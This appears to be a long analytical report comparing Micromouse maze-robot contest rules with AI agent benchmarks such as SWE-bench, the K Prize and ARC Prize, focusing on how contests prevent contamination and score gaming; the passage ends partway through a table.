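# How far Micromouse rules can carry over to AI agent benchmarks

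## How a Micromouse contest and an agent benchmark work

Micromouse is a contest for small self-driving robots. Each robot, or mouse, must find its way from the corner of a maze to the centre, with no map beforehand and no help on the way. Engineers have held these contests since the late 1970s. The thirty-seventh annual contest at APEC, an American power-electronics conference, had 15 mice and took place in San Antonio in March 2026 (APEC, 2026).

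Like a Micromouse contest, a benchmark for AI agents is a test with a scoring rule. It has a fixed set of tasks, and people use it to compare programs that carry out work in several steps, such as repairing faulty code. In both cases a good score is supposed to mean that the contestant can handle a problem it has never seen, but there are ways to get the score without that ability. Micromouse organisers have spent more than forty years writing rules to prevent this, and some of those rules might help people who test agents.

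### The contest

The maze is a square board of 16 by 16 cells, each 18 centimetres across, so it is a little under three metres a side. The mouse starts in a corner, and the goal is a small open room in the middle. Builders know all this in advance, but they don't know where the walls are until officials uncover the maze on the day of the contest. After this reveal, builders may not change the mouse's code.

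A session usually lasts seven or ten minutes, enough for several runs from start to finish. According to *Classic Micromouse* by UKMARS, the British society for the sport, the first run is normally a search in which the mouse heads for the goal and maps every wall it detects. It may then explore further to find the route it can drive fastest, which need not be the one with the fewest cells. After that it returns to the start and makes a series of runs, each quicker than the last, and the shortest time wins. The handler can clean the tyres and often set the speed, but the mouse works out everything else.

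In flood fill, a common search method, the mouse's program numbers every cell with its distance in steps from the goal, assuming that the only walls are those the mouse has already seen. The mouse moves to a neighbouring cell with a lower number. When its sensors find a wall in the way, the program recalculates and some of the numbers rise. Early on, the numbers are mostly too low and the mouse runs into dead ends. Once it has seen enough of the maze, the numbers along its best route are true distances, and the mouse can follow them to the goal. The fast runs therefore use the same code as the slow run and depend on what the mouse itself recorded during it, minutes earlier.

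Some contests score more than the best time. At APEC in 2026, KOGUMA-CHAN.Mk3 from Tokyo University of Science had the fastest run but came second to a British mouse with a better score. UKMARS's *History* records the same thing happening in London in 1992.

### The wall follower and the moved goal

The first contest used a different maze, and its result led to the modern design. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum announced the contest in May 1977 and received more than 6,000 entries. Its editors wanted a "thinking mouse" that could solve a maze and avoid repeating its mistakes on later tries. Only 15 mice remained by the final in New York in 1979, and six of them solved the maze at least once, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The amazing micromice* (1979).

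Two of the six, Moonlight Special and Moonlight Express, did what the editors had hoped for. They explored on the first run, stored the junctions in memory, and took the shortest route on the second and third. But the $1,000 grand prize went to another mouse from the same team, Moonlight Flash, which kept no map and followed the right-hand wall.

*On Micromice and the First European Micromouse Competition* (Caplinger, 1980) explained that wall following worked because the American maze, a 13 by 13 grid, had an entrance and an exit. When both openings are in the outer wall, the wall on one side of the entrance runs unbroken to the exit, so a machine that never loses that wall must come out. Its route may be long. In IEEE Spectrum's *The battle of the wall huggers* (1979), the shortest path is 8 metres, compared with 15.83 along the right-hand wall and 30.05 along the left. Practice made no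 real difference to Moonlight Flash, which took 30.04 seconds on its first run, then 30.62, then 29.78.

Luck also helped Moonlight Flash. The final's maze favoured right-hand wall followers, a choice that IEEE Spectrum (1979) called arbitrary. At the same average speed, Moonlight Flash would have needed about 57 seconds if it had followed the left wall, and would have lost to Harvey Wallbanger, the other well-known wall follower in the contest, which finished in 41.68 seconds.

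John Billingsley, an engineer at Portsmouth Polytechnic, was about to start a European version. Billingsley (1985), in *Alternative robotics*, recalled that the American contest offered prizes for the fastest first run and the best learning run, and that some people tried to outlaw the wall follower once it began to win. He thought this was unfair to the wall follower and that the rules were at fault. A prize for the fastest first run doesn't reward a good map, because the map is still empty when that run starts. To fix this, Billingsley put the target at the centre and surrounded it with closed routes, a ring that Caplinger called a moat. The walls around the goal no longer connect with the outer wall, so a mouse that follows the outer wall goes round the centre and ends up back at the start. Billingsley also published the size of the maze and the position of the target, so only the layout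 of the walls was left to discover.

Nine mice competed under the new rule at the first European final, in London in September 1980. In a possible four and a half hours of maze time, only Sterling Mouse reached the centre, with some human handling on the way. It felt for the walls with strips of brass. UKMARS puts its speed at about 0.18 metres per second, roughly a third of Moonlight Flash's average in New York.

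Moving the goal had closed off one shortcut, but the results then depended mostly on mechanics rather than intelligence. Most of the London mice failed because they could not drive straight, misread a wall or caught on a piece of tape. "Anybody can write a maze-solving algorithm in a day," one builder told New Scientist (*Micromouse is a good mover but lacks breakthrough*, 1980), and a member of the Finnish team named steering as the biggest problem. The next rule change, in 1981, gave each mouse fifteen minutes and counted its best run, which Billingsley said "put a premium on learning ability". By 1984 the European winner, Enterprise, was covering a shortest path of seventy squares in 27 seconds.

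Wall following later came back as a beginners' class. The *UK Micromouse Maze Solver Rules* (2009) specify the same kind of board, with the goal still at the centre, but with walls laid so that a mouse following the left-hand wall will eventually reach the goal. The organisers can therefore decide whether a mouse needs a map by changing where they place some of the walls.

### The benchmark

In an agent benchmark the contestant is an agent, which consists of a model and a harness. The model is a trained network whose fixed weights determine what text it produces from the text it receives. Because a model can only produce text, it needs the harness (also called a "scaffold"), the software that lets it act. The harness sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools. The model replies with a command, such as one to open a certain file. The harness carries out the command and returns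 the result, and this repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the budget runs out. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together.

The other benchmark terms are close to those used in the maze contest. A task is one problem with a stated test of success, and a run is one attempt at a task. A grader, usually a program, decides whether the attempt succeeded.

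SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, is a good example because its tasks come from real work. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) began with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept accepted changes that resolved a reported problem and modified the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after each repair and discarded every case where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

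For each task, the agent receives a problem report and the code as it stood before the developer repaired it. The average report has 195 words, and the average codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The developer's repair changed about 33 lines on average. Much of the work is therefore finding the code to change, and an agent that opens files and searches for names explores much as a mouse does on its first run.

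One task comes from SymPy, an algebra library, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) shows it in full. A function named `kernS` should turn the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` into a formula, but it crashes because it uses a variable before giving it a value. The user's bug report contains the error message and the few lines of code that trigger the crash. The agent has to find the function, work out the cause and edit the code. The grader then runs a test that the agent has not seen, which calls `kernS` with the same text and checks that the right formula comes back. The grader also reruns tests that passed before the edit, to make sure they still do. The task counts as solved only if both sets of tests pass, and no person judges the quality of the code. The agent's score is the percentage of tasks solved.

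OpenAI published that example along with SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of the benchmark. Some of the original hidden tests rejected correct repairs, and some of the reports were too vague to act on, so OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers checking each task. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and became the version that most people quote.

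Scores have risen sharply. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the original tasks. It was hardly an agent then, because a search program picked out some files and the model wrote its repair in one go. Anthropic reports a rise from 40% to more than 80% on the Verified version within a year. OpenAI has since dropped that version and gives its reasons in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. On the public part of a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*. Other successors cover languages besides Python, or issue reports that include images, according to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026).

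Any such score depends partly on the harness. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of a smaller set of SWE-bench tasks with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. The builders in London who had a sound algorithm but a mouse that could not steer faced a similar problem.

The choice of tasks matters in SWE-bench Verified as the layout of the walls does in a maze. Brand and Denain (2025) observed in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that keeping only accepted changes that come with tests favours small, isolated bugs. The developers who checked the tasks estimated that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them in under an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from the web framework Django. A high score is good evidence of skill at small, clearly described repairs in well-known Python projects, but weaker evidence of skill at designing new systems or working with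 private company code.

### Side by side

Robot contests have been treated as benchmarks before. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) lists established competitions as one source of benchmark tests. It describes the European RockIn contest, which scored whole robots on a task separately from single subsystems. Like RockIn's whole-robot scoring, SWE-bench tests a complete system on a task.

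No one seems to have compared the Micromouse rules with those of agent benchmarks, so this report's comparison is new. The closest work is *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), which puts language models into mazes described in text. The models in its baseline test, mostly small ones, did no better than a random walk once the maze reached five cells by four. The paper uses mazes, as Micromouse does, but it studies whether agents can form an internal model of their surroundings.

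| | Micromouse | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Contestant | Body, sensors and code | Model and harness |
| Problem | One maze | Hundreds or thousands of repairs |
| Reveal | On the day, after the builders have finished | In 2023, before most current agents existed |
| One run | A drive from the corner to the centre | An attempt at one repair |
| Score | Usually the best time | Share of tasks that pass every test |

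The most important row is the reveal. The agent does not see SWE-bench's tests while it works, but the reports, the developers' repairs and the tests all come from public projects, and anyone can download the whole set. On the morning of a Micromouse contest, nobody outside the organising team has seen the maze walls.

The maze is also set up in one hall for one day, with judges watching, whereas a builder can run an agent on SWE-bench at home at any time, change something and run it again.

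The two kinds of run also don't match exactly. A mouse carries its map from one run to the next, and the contest rewards it for that. An agent normally starts each task with no memory of the others and explores within a single run, so one attempt at a repair is closer to a mouse's whole session than to one of its runs. A rule about what may happen "between runs" could therefore mean something quite different for an agent.

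Given those differences, we can ask what each Micromouse rule ensures in the maze and whether it would ensure the same thing for a set of tasks like SWE-bench's. Moonlight Flash is a useful example because it won without breaking any rules, even though it lacked the ability the contest was meant to test.

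## What the Micromouse rules forbid and what they take for granted

Each Micromouse organiser publishes its own rules, and three rulebooks show how much they vary. UKMARS's *UK Micromouse Classic Rules* cover the full-size contest in Britain. They follow the Japanese rules almost clause for clause, and UKMARS (2018) is a translation of those Japanese rules. APEC (2009) has a more elaborate scoring system. IEEE's *MicroMouse Competition Rules* (2020) are for student teams in one American region of IEEE, an engineers' association.

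All three sets of rules are meant to make the mouse work out the maze for itself, but they differ on what a handler may still do to the mouse after seeing the walls.

| | UK contest | APEC contest, 2009 | IEEE student contest, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the handler load a new program after the reveal? | No | Only by swapping a chip and erasing the map | No |
| May the handler choose a strategy? | The rules do not mention it | Not at the start, and later only after erasing the map | Yes, with switches |
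| May the handler pick up a running mouse? | With the judges' permission | With permission, at a cost of 2 seconds | At any time, at a cost of 30 seconds |
| Time and runs | 10 minutes, 5 runs | 7 minutes, 7 runs | 10 minutes, any number of runs |
| What counts | Fastest run | Fastest run after adjustments for searching and touching | Fastest run |

### New code and maze information

Under the British rules, once the maze is revealed, the handler may not enter information about it, load a program, change a ROM (the chip that stores the program) or plug the mouse into a separate computer to give it instructions. The IEEE rules contain much the same ban and give the reason for it. A team may not feed the mouse information about the maze, and "therefore" it may not change ROMs or download programs. The organisers were worried that new code could contain a hidden map. A judge has no practical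 way to find one during a ten-minute session, so a ban on all new code is much easier to enforce.

APEC's rules are looser here. Handlers still may not give the mouse information about the maze, but they may replace parts during the session if they erase the mouse's memory of the maze before restarting. The rule's examples are batteries and EPROMs (a reusable kind of program chip). So a builder who has watched the mouse skid on every corner could fit a chip with new code for gentler turns and start again from an empty map.

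None of the three rulebooks explains how officials should enforce the ban on new information. Other organisers have dealt with this by holding on to the mice. Under the *UK Micromouse Maze Solver Rules*, officials accept the mice before unveiling the maze and keep them in view. New Technology Foundation's *Important Notice Concerning Micromouse Classic in All Japan Micromouse Contest* (2014) sets a stricter procedure for the final, in which staff keep every mouse in a designated area and each operator collects their mouse just before its turn and returns it afterwards.

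The wait between the reveal of the maze and a mouse's turn can be long. Peter Harrison, a British builder, reported on the website Micromouse Online that the beginners' class at the 2010 All Japan contest had 121 entries with seven minutes each. It took all day, even after the organisers opened a second maze. A contestant near the end of the queue had hours to study the walls with a laptop within reach.

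### Touching the mouse and erasing its map

In Britain, the judges let a handler pick up a running mouse if it has clearly malfunctioned. They may also agree to requests to pick it up for other reasons, but the handler must then erase everything the mouse has recorded about the maze. Otherwise, a handler who saw the mouse driving into a long dead end could lift it out with its map intact, and would be doing part of the search for it. APEC's rules explicitly forbid a handler from restarting a mouse merely because it has taken a wrong turn.

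The British rules also forbid handlers from correcting the mouse's map or erasing part of it. Harrison's report shows why a handler might want to. His mouse, Decimus 2, reached the centre in about 1 minute 16 seconds and carried on exploring. In a far corner it failed to detect a wall and drove into it. Harrison later concluded that the program must have recorded an extra wall nearby, across cells that both known routes had to use. With no route left on its map, the mouse did not move when he pressed the start button. He picked it up twice to look at it and learned that each lift from the start square counted as one of his five runs. He then cleared the whole memory and began again, but Decimus 2 hit the same wall and again ended up with no route on its map.

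Deleting the false wall would have repaired the map quickly, but the handler would also have been giving the mouse information about the maze, namely that a particular passage was open. Erasing the whole map avoids this because an empty map contains nothing the handler selected.

The IEEE rules penalise handling the mouse but don't require the team to erase its map of the maze. A team may abort a run at any time and for any reason. If the team puts the mouse back at the start, the next run takes a 30-second penalty. That is nearly five times as long as the best run at APEC in 2026, so the penalised run is worthless to a fast mouse. But if the mouse then drives back to the start by itself, the following run has no penalty and can still use the map. A team may also free a stuck mouse by hand, as long as it takes care not to change the mouse's heading.

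### How much a switch can tell a mouse

Many mice have buttons or small switches. APEC's rules forbid a starting procedure that offers the handler a choice of strategies, and the handler may not operate speed or strategy controls later without erasing the map. The IEEE rules, by contrast, allow a team to change switch settings to select an algorithm, and to change speed settings.

Like IEEE's rules, Robotex International's *Maze Rules*, revised in February 2026, let contestants change switch positions after the maze is revealed. RoboGames' *Maze Solving / Micromouse Rules* try to limit such changes by letting a handler switch algorithms, for example from left-turning to right-turning, but not enter information about the maze. The Robotex and RoboGames rules both descend from North American rules of 1986.

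The line doesn't hold, because the handler chooses after looking at the maze. A choice that depends on the walls carries information about them, however the switches are labeled. Three on-off switches have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 settings, so one choice can give the mouse at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the maze, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A handler who would have picked the same setting for any maze passes none. A handler who chooses afresh before each of five runs has 8⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences, and so can pass up to 15 bits. The IEEE contest doesn't cap the number of runs, so only the ten-minute time limit restricts the total.

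Three bits would not describe much of a maze, but a builder can decide in advance what they should encode. In New York in 1979, one bit was enough to encode whether to follow the right-hand or left-hand wall, and that choice made a difference of about 27 seconds for Moonlight Flash. The same bit would not help in the IEEE contest, because the rules place the goal where a wall follower cannot find it. A more useful bit there would record whether the mouse has already found the best route.

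In Japan, a handler could retrieve the mouse from the centre without a penalty. Harrison noticed that a handler who saw that the mouse had found the optimal path could then press a button to start a fast run and skip the rest of the search. He called this strategy "open to abuse" and added that Japanese contestants commonly changed settings between runs. The *UK Micromouse Maze Solver Rules* forbid something very similar. When time is running out, the mouse's own program must decide whether to start a fast run, and the handler must give the judges the starting procedure at registration.

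The current British rules don't mention switches on the mouse. Their ban on entering maze information covers a switch used for that purpose, but a judge who sees an operator press a button can't tell what the button does. New Technology Foundation's *Rules for Classicmouse* (2019) at least mentions switches, forbidding an operator to use a "switch or its kind" to change what the mouse has learned.

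There is a decent argument for the switches. The IEEE rules warn that the painted floor may be slick, and a team that lowers the speed after a skid is responding to the floor and not to the layout. The trouble is that the same switch serves both purposes. APEC's compromise is also incomplete. Erasing the map removes what the mouse has learned, but the handler still remembers the maze when choosing the new setting, so up to 3 bits get through each time. What the erasure does is make them expensive, since the mouse has to search again. (A builder who changes an agent's settings after a poor score passes on information in the same way.)

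### What APEC's score rewards

The UK and IEEE contests go by the fastest run. APEC calculates a score for every run and keeps the lowest:

score = run time + maze time ÷ 30 − 2 seconds if nobody has touched the mouse

The maze time is the time between switching the mouse on and the start of that run. In APEC's example, a mouse that nobody has touched makes a 20-second run after 4 minutes on the maze. A thirtieth of 4 minutes is 8 seconds, so the score is 20 + 8 − 2 = 26 seconds.

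The 20 rewards fast driving. The 8 is a penalty for exploration, one second for every thirty spent exploring. It favors a mouse that finds a good route without searching the whole maze, since further searching improves the score only if it shortens the run by more than a thirtieth of the time the search takes. An agent benchmark could penalize exploration in the same way. The 2 is a bonus for running without help, which the mouse loses for all later runs once a handler has had to help it.

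The scoring rule for touching a mouse has changed over time. According to APEC (2026), the penalty was 10 seconds at the 1987 world final in London. APEC (1996) instead gave untouched mice a 3-second bonus, so the same example came to 25. By 2026 the bonus had been replaced by a 2-second penalty for mice that a handler had touched. Replacing a 2-second bonus with a 2-second penalty adds 2 seconds to every score and leaves the order unchanged.

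The exploration charge decided the 2026 contest. APEC's results give every completed run, and both leading mice got their best score on their second:

| | Run time | Maze time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimus-5A | 6.946 s | 58.028 s | 8.879 |
| KOGUMA-CHAN.Mk3 | 6.462 s | 73.377 s | 8.908 |

KOGUMA-CHAN drove almost half a second faster, but it had been on the maze about 15 seconds longer. The extra maze time added 0.51 seconds to its score, and it lost by 0.03 seconds. Its third run was the fastest of the night at 6.308 seconds but scored 12.305, because its maze time had reached two minutes by then and it also had a touch penalty.

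KOGUMA-CHAN would have won under the UK or IEEE system, or if APEC had set the penalty at a thirty-second of the maze time instead of a thirtieth. The choice of thirty is arbitrary, so when two contestants are this close, the ranking depends on how the organisers chose to weigh exploration against speed.

The limits on time and runs restrict how many risks a mouse can take. UB IEEE's *Competition Rules*, a guide by students at the University at Buffalo, explains that mice often keep speeding up until they crash or run out of time. Since only the best result counts, a crash does little harm as long as another run remains. A limit of five runs allows a few such gambles, while the IEEE contest allows as many as fit into ten minutes.

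### Two controllers on one chassis

A builder might get around those limits by entering the same machine twice, so APEC forbids moving any part from one mouse to another, with a possible exception for batteries. In APEC's example, a chassis with two alternative controllers (the electronics that run the program) counts as one mouse with one time allocation, and the builder must clear the memory when changing controllers.

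Under this rule, a second controller on the same chassis gets only the time that the first left unused. Without it, a builder could enter a cautious controller first and watch how the chassis coped with the maze. The builder could then re-enter the same chassis under another name, with a bolder controller and a fresh seven minutes, and keep the better result.

The 2009 text gives the shared allocation as 10 minutes in one sentence, but the limit is 7 minutes elsewhere. The 10 seems to be left over from the 1996 edition, which has the same sentence and gave every mouse 10 minutes.

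The rule doesn't stop a builder from making two complete mice. According to UKMARS, Dave Otten of MIT won first and second prize in London in 1987 with Mitee Mouse I and Mitee Mouse II. Otten now chairs the APEC contest, which will accept only one mouse per handler in 2027. In Japan, the New Technology Foundation lets a group bring only one of several technically similar mice to the final. *Micromouse Competition Rules* (Misra and Adler, 2018) barred near-identical mice from the same school in the IEEE region's contest. The 2020 edition has no such clause and lets a university register any number of teams.

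APEC can count mice by their chassis because a chassis takes months to build and a judge can recognise it. An agent has no chassis, so anyone borrowing the rule would first have to decide which part of an agent determines whether two entries count as the same contestant.

### What the rules assume

The Micromouse rules work partly because of conditions that they mostly leave unstated. The maze layout is new, and the mouse starts without knowing it. The same physical mouse makes every run, in public and with no outside connection. Most of these conditions follow from holding the contest in a hall with one maze and one mouse on it at a time, but a benchmark organiser would have to arrange each one deliberately.

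**The layout is new.** A 16 by 16 grid has 480 places where a wall could stand between neighbouring cells, 15 in each row and 15 in each column. Each can be open or closed, so there are up to 2⁴⁸⁰ layouts, a number with 145 digits.

The rules reduce this somewhat. The goal has no walls inside it, which fixes 4 wall positions, and the three-sided start square fixes 2 more. Every post except the one at the centre must also touch at least one wall. For each of the 224 such posts inside the maze, this excludes one of the 16 possible arrangements of the four surrounding walls, the one with no walls. If we treat the posts as independent, about one layout in two million (2²¹) meets this requirement, which still leaves roughly 2⁴⁵⁰ layouts.

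So chance will never produce the same maze twice, but people might, because they don't draw mazes at random. Micromouse Online's *japan 2010 finals* (2010) found that year's maze less elegant than usual and suggested that the regular designer had not made it, so experienced contestants can recognise a designer's style. Micromouse Online's *Micromouse Maze Files and mazetool* is a public collection of more than 400 mazes, many from past contests, and in a couple of cases two contests seem to have used the same one. A Spanish contest avoids both problems. According to rafacouto's *OSHWDEM Mazes*, the organisers run a maze generator on the big screen as the competition begins and then set up the walls to match.

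**The mouse starts without knowledge of the maze.** The three rulebooks restrict what a handler may enter after the maze is revealed, but not what the builder stored in the mouse beforehand. A maze has 480 positions where a wall may or may not stand, so it fits in 60 bytes. An archive of 400 mazes needs about 24,000 bytes, and Decimus-5A has roughly forty times that much program memory. A mouse could carry the whole archive and compare it with the walls it meets. If each wall ruled out half of the remaining mazes, nine walls would be enough to identify one maze among 400. If the organisers reused an old maze, the mouse would have the complete map within a few cells of the start, without help from its handler and without breaking the British, APEC or IEEE rules.

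I know of no mouse that has done this, and with new mazes it would be wasted effort.

The rules of a Lithuanian contest, Robot's Intellect's *Labyrinth* (2022), allow the robot to collect information about the maze only during its runs.

**The same mouse makes every run.** A mouse that takes a wrong turn has to drive back. Its builder can't copy it at a junction, send the copies in different directions and keep the one that finds the way. The rules only have to prevent simpler tricks, such as changing the mouse between runs. The IEEE rules forbid a team to alter the mouse's weight once its ten minutes have started, and give the example of removing a bulky set of sensors after mapping the maze. Without that rule, a team could map the maze with all its sensors and then race a lighter mouse.

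**All the runs happen in public.** APEC's 2026 contest had seats for about 200 people on either side of the maze and projected an overhead view with live timing on a large screen. Everyone could see how many runs a mouse had made and whether its handler had touched it. Nobody could make a hundred private attempts at the contest maze and report only the best, though teams could practise on other mazes as much as they liked, and the builders of FrankenMouse tested their exact code in a simulator.

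**The mouse has no outside connection.** All three rulebooks require the mouse to be self-contained. IEEE adds that this excludes remote controls, and the British rules forbid connecting the mouse to a separate console to give it instructions. APEC's 2009 text doesn't mention radio. New Technology Foundation, which runs the Japanese contest, is more explicit in its line-following event. Its *Rules for Robotrace* (2019) forbid control by wired or wireless communication outside the starting zone. The equipment for such a link is now common. One mouse at APEC in 2026, Cutting Through The Fog, listed a Bluetooth module, and at least two others used controller boards with Bluetooth built in. Builders presumably want it for testing, but a spectator could not tell whether a radio was on.

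## Locking the agent before the tasks are revealed

At the All Japan Micromouse final, staff keep every mouse in a designated area until its turn, so operators can't reprogram their mice after studying the maze walls. A benchmark organiser can do the same with agents by having builders submit their code and model weights by a deadline, then running the agents on tasks the builders haven't seen.

The companies with the strongest models generally don't hand over their weights, because anyone with a copy could run the model without paying for it. To test such a model, the organiser sends the tasks over the internet to the company's servers. The organiser then has to trust that the model doesn't change once the tasks start arriving, and that nobody at the company keeps the tasks for later.

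### The K Prize

In December 2024 Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, offered $1 million for an open-source AI that could solve more than 90% of the tasks in a new version of SWE-bench. He loved the original but worried that teams could train agents on its public test set. Most models have also trained on the GitHub projects that supplied the tasks. Konwinski wondered "how the leaderboard would change if the test set weren't public", so he set up the K Prize, a contest whose test was created after the entries were in.

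Teams built their agents from open-source code and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They submitted the agents through Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, by 12 March 2025, after which no team could enter or change an agent. The organisers then waited for people to report new bugs on GitHub and used an adapted version of SWE-bench's collection software to turn issues raised since the deadline into tasks. After three months, they ran the agents offline on these tasks.

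The K Prize has a stricter lock than Micromouse. When competitors put their mice on the table, the maze designer already knows the maze and could leak it. Nobody could have leaked the K Prize tasks when entries were locked on 12 March 2025, because nobody had reported the bugs yet.

The agents had to run offline for the lock to work. By June the bug reports and the developers' repairs were on the public web, where a connected agent could have looked them up. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Kaggle staff, describes Kaggle's standard arrangement for this, in which competitors submit their models to an isolated server that holds the test data and has no network access.

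The same paper describes CAFA 5, a biology contest with a similar lock. In it, 1,625 teams predicted functions that no laboratory had yet determined, for proteins with known sequences. Laboratories published some of the answers over the following months, and the organisers scored the predictions against them.

K Prize entrants could in principle have filed GitHub issues that suited their own agents, since anyone can report a bug there. This would have been like a Micromouse contestant placing a few of the maze walls. An entrant would also have needed a project's developers to accept a fix that came with tests, which would have taken a lot of work, and there is no sign that anyone tried.

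According to Konwinski's *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, 616 teams entered and the first prizes were due on 11 June. The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, received $50,000 for an agent that solved 7.5% of the tasks.

### Why the winning score was so low

*New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*, an article on the news site Digital Watch, summed up the result as top AI models solving just 7.5% of coding tasks. This overstates the result, since the strongest models of early 2025 were not in the contest because their makers had not released the weights. The article later describes the prize as a challenge for smaller models.

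Still, 7.5% is far below the scores on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's account of the year's progress on that benchmark starts at 40%, which is more than five times as high. Some of the gap may come from contamination, if agents do better on the old public tasks because their models have seen the answers. The contest was meant to test this explanation, but the two tests differ in several other ways that would also lower the contest score.

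Besides the models, the quality of the tasks also differs. Without the kind of hand check that OpenAI gave SWE-bench, a set collected in a similar way will probably contain some tasks that no agent can pass. If more than a tenth of the tasks were impossible to pass, nobody could win the million dollars.

The scoring rule may have mattered too. SWE-bench scores a wrong repair the same as a blank answer, so an agent should attempt every issue. Suppose a contest gives one point for a correct repair, deducts one for a wrong repair and gives nothing for skipping. If the agent's chance of success on an issue is *p*, an attempt earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points, and the agent should skip every issue where *p* is below one half.

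To see how much this can change a result, suppose an agent faces 100 issues and has a 60% chance of solving each of 20 easy ones and a 15% chance of solving each of the other 80. If it attempts them all, it solves about 12 easy and 12 hard issues, or 24%. Under the penalty rule, the same agent should attempt only the easy ones, so it solves 12%, fails on 8%, and scores a net 4%. If the K Prize's rule discouraged doubtful attempts, the winning agent could probably have repaired more than 7.5% of the issues under SWE-bench's rule.

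So the result leaves open Konwinski's question about the leaderboard. A better test would be to also run the winning agent on the old SWE-bench tasks, with the same hardware, time limit and scoring rule. If it solved 10% of them, contamination could explain very little of the gap. If it solved 40%, contamination could explain much of the gap, although the old tasks might also be easier.

A second round with newer open-weight models would also help. When the first round closed, Konwinski wrote that his team was already working on the next phase, but no results from it seem to have appeared.

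### ARC Prize 2026

A larger contest with the same kind of lock ended in December 2026. It used ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks devised by the AI researcher François Chollet. In an ARC-AGI-2 task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output, and must work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses small games with no instructions or stated goal, so an agent has to learn by playing what its actions do and how to win.

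The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs a yearly contest on these puzzles through Kaggle. Under the 2026 rules on ARC Prize's website, agents had no internet access while they ran, which excluded any agent that relied on a hosted model such as GPT or Claude. Submissions closed on 2 November, and the results came out on 4 December. On the ARC-AGI-2 track, an agent had two guesses for each test grid. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a guess has to match the correct output exactly.

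Teams also had to publish their code before they received their official scores on the private tasks. If the scores came first, a team with a commercially valuable method could advertise its result and keep the method secret. Publishing first also helps lock the agent, because other people then have copies of the code and the team can't quietly replace it after seeing its score.

Publishing code during the contest does limited harm if it doesn't reveal the hidden tasks. ARC Prize gave its first mid-season award, $37,500, for an open-source ARC-AGI-3 agent while other teams were still revising theirs. Those teams could copy its methods but could learn nothing from it about the hidden games.

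ARC Prize's lock also differs from the K Prize's because its private tasks already existed when teams submitted their agents. The lock therefore works only if the organisers can keep those tasks secret. Sculley and colleagues describe a Kaggle contest on predicting earthquakes where secrecy failed because a research paper had described the test data, with summary statistics and a graph. A few teams found the paper and used it to their advantage, which locking the entries would not have prevented.

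#### Fitting an agent into the contest

Running a capable agent offline can take a lot of work. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a top-ranked entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits each, the parameters alone would fill 352 gigabytes, but the four Nvidia L4 graphics processors that ran the entry on the ARC-AGI-2 track have only 96 gigabytes of memory between them.

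To make the model fit, Frieder removed some of its "experts" (groups of weights that the model uses only for some inputs) and stored the rest at three bits per weight. At three bits for every weight, the full model would need 66 gigabytes, leaving some room for the agents' working memory. Storing weights this coarsely makes a model lose some accuracy, so Frieder trained it further to recover as much as possible. A company that tests its own model on its own servers does not need these steps.

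On ARC-AGI-3, each agent tries a short series of actions, compares the results with its guess about the rules, and writes confirmed rules in files it can consult later. This does not break the code lock, because the files are the agent's own record of the game, like the map a mouse makes on its search run, and Frieder did not train any weights on the test games.

One ARC-AGI-3 submission switched to a second set of weights six hours into its nine-hour run. Both sets of weights and the time of the switch were in the entry from the start, so Frieder could not have based the change on anything that happened in the games, even though the switch resembles changing a Micromouse's controller partway through.

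#### The results

Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private tasks. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. Four teams passed 85%, the level at which the foundation had promised a bonus. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's score came from the hidden part of the test.

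*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, agrees with the previous year's figure, reporting 24% at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. The 2025 contest had 1,455 teams, compared with 8,466 across the two tracks in 2026.

Agents in both the K Prize and the ARC-AGI-2 contest ran offline on open models, and in 2025 both winning scores were low. A year later, offline agents were solving nine in ten of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so the lock itself doesn't force scores down. The K Prize's winning score of 7.5% may in good part reflect what people could do with open-weight models in early 2025. Puzzles and software repairs are very different, though, so this comparison is only suggestive.

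On ARC-AGI-3, the hosted models were not far ahead of the best offline agent. With the harness that ARC Prize uses to compare companies, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. The offline agent's score was between the two. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with ARC Prize's other harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI, and it is unclear which harness should count. These comparisons are rough because ARC Prize does not send its private tasks to hosted models.

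### Public, semi-private and private tasks

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* divides the tasks into three sets, according to who gets to see them.

| Set | Who has access | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research and practice |
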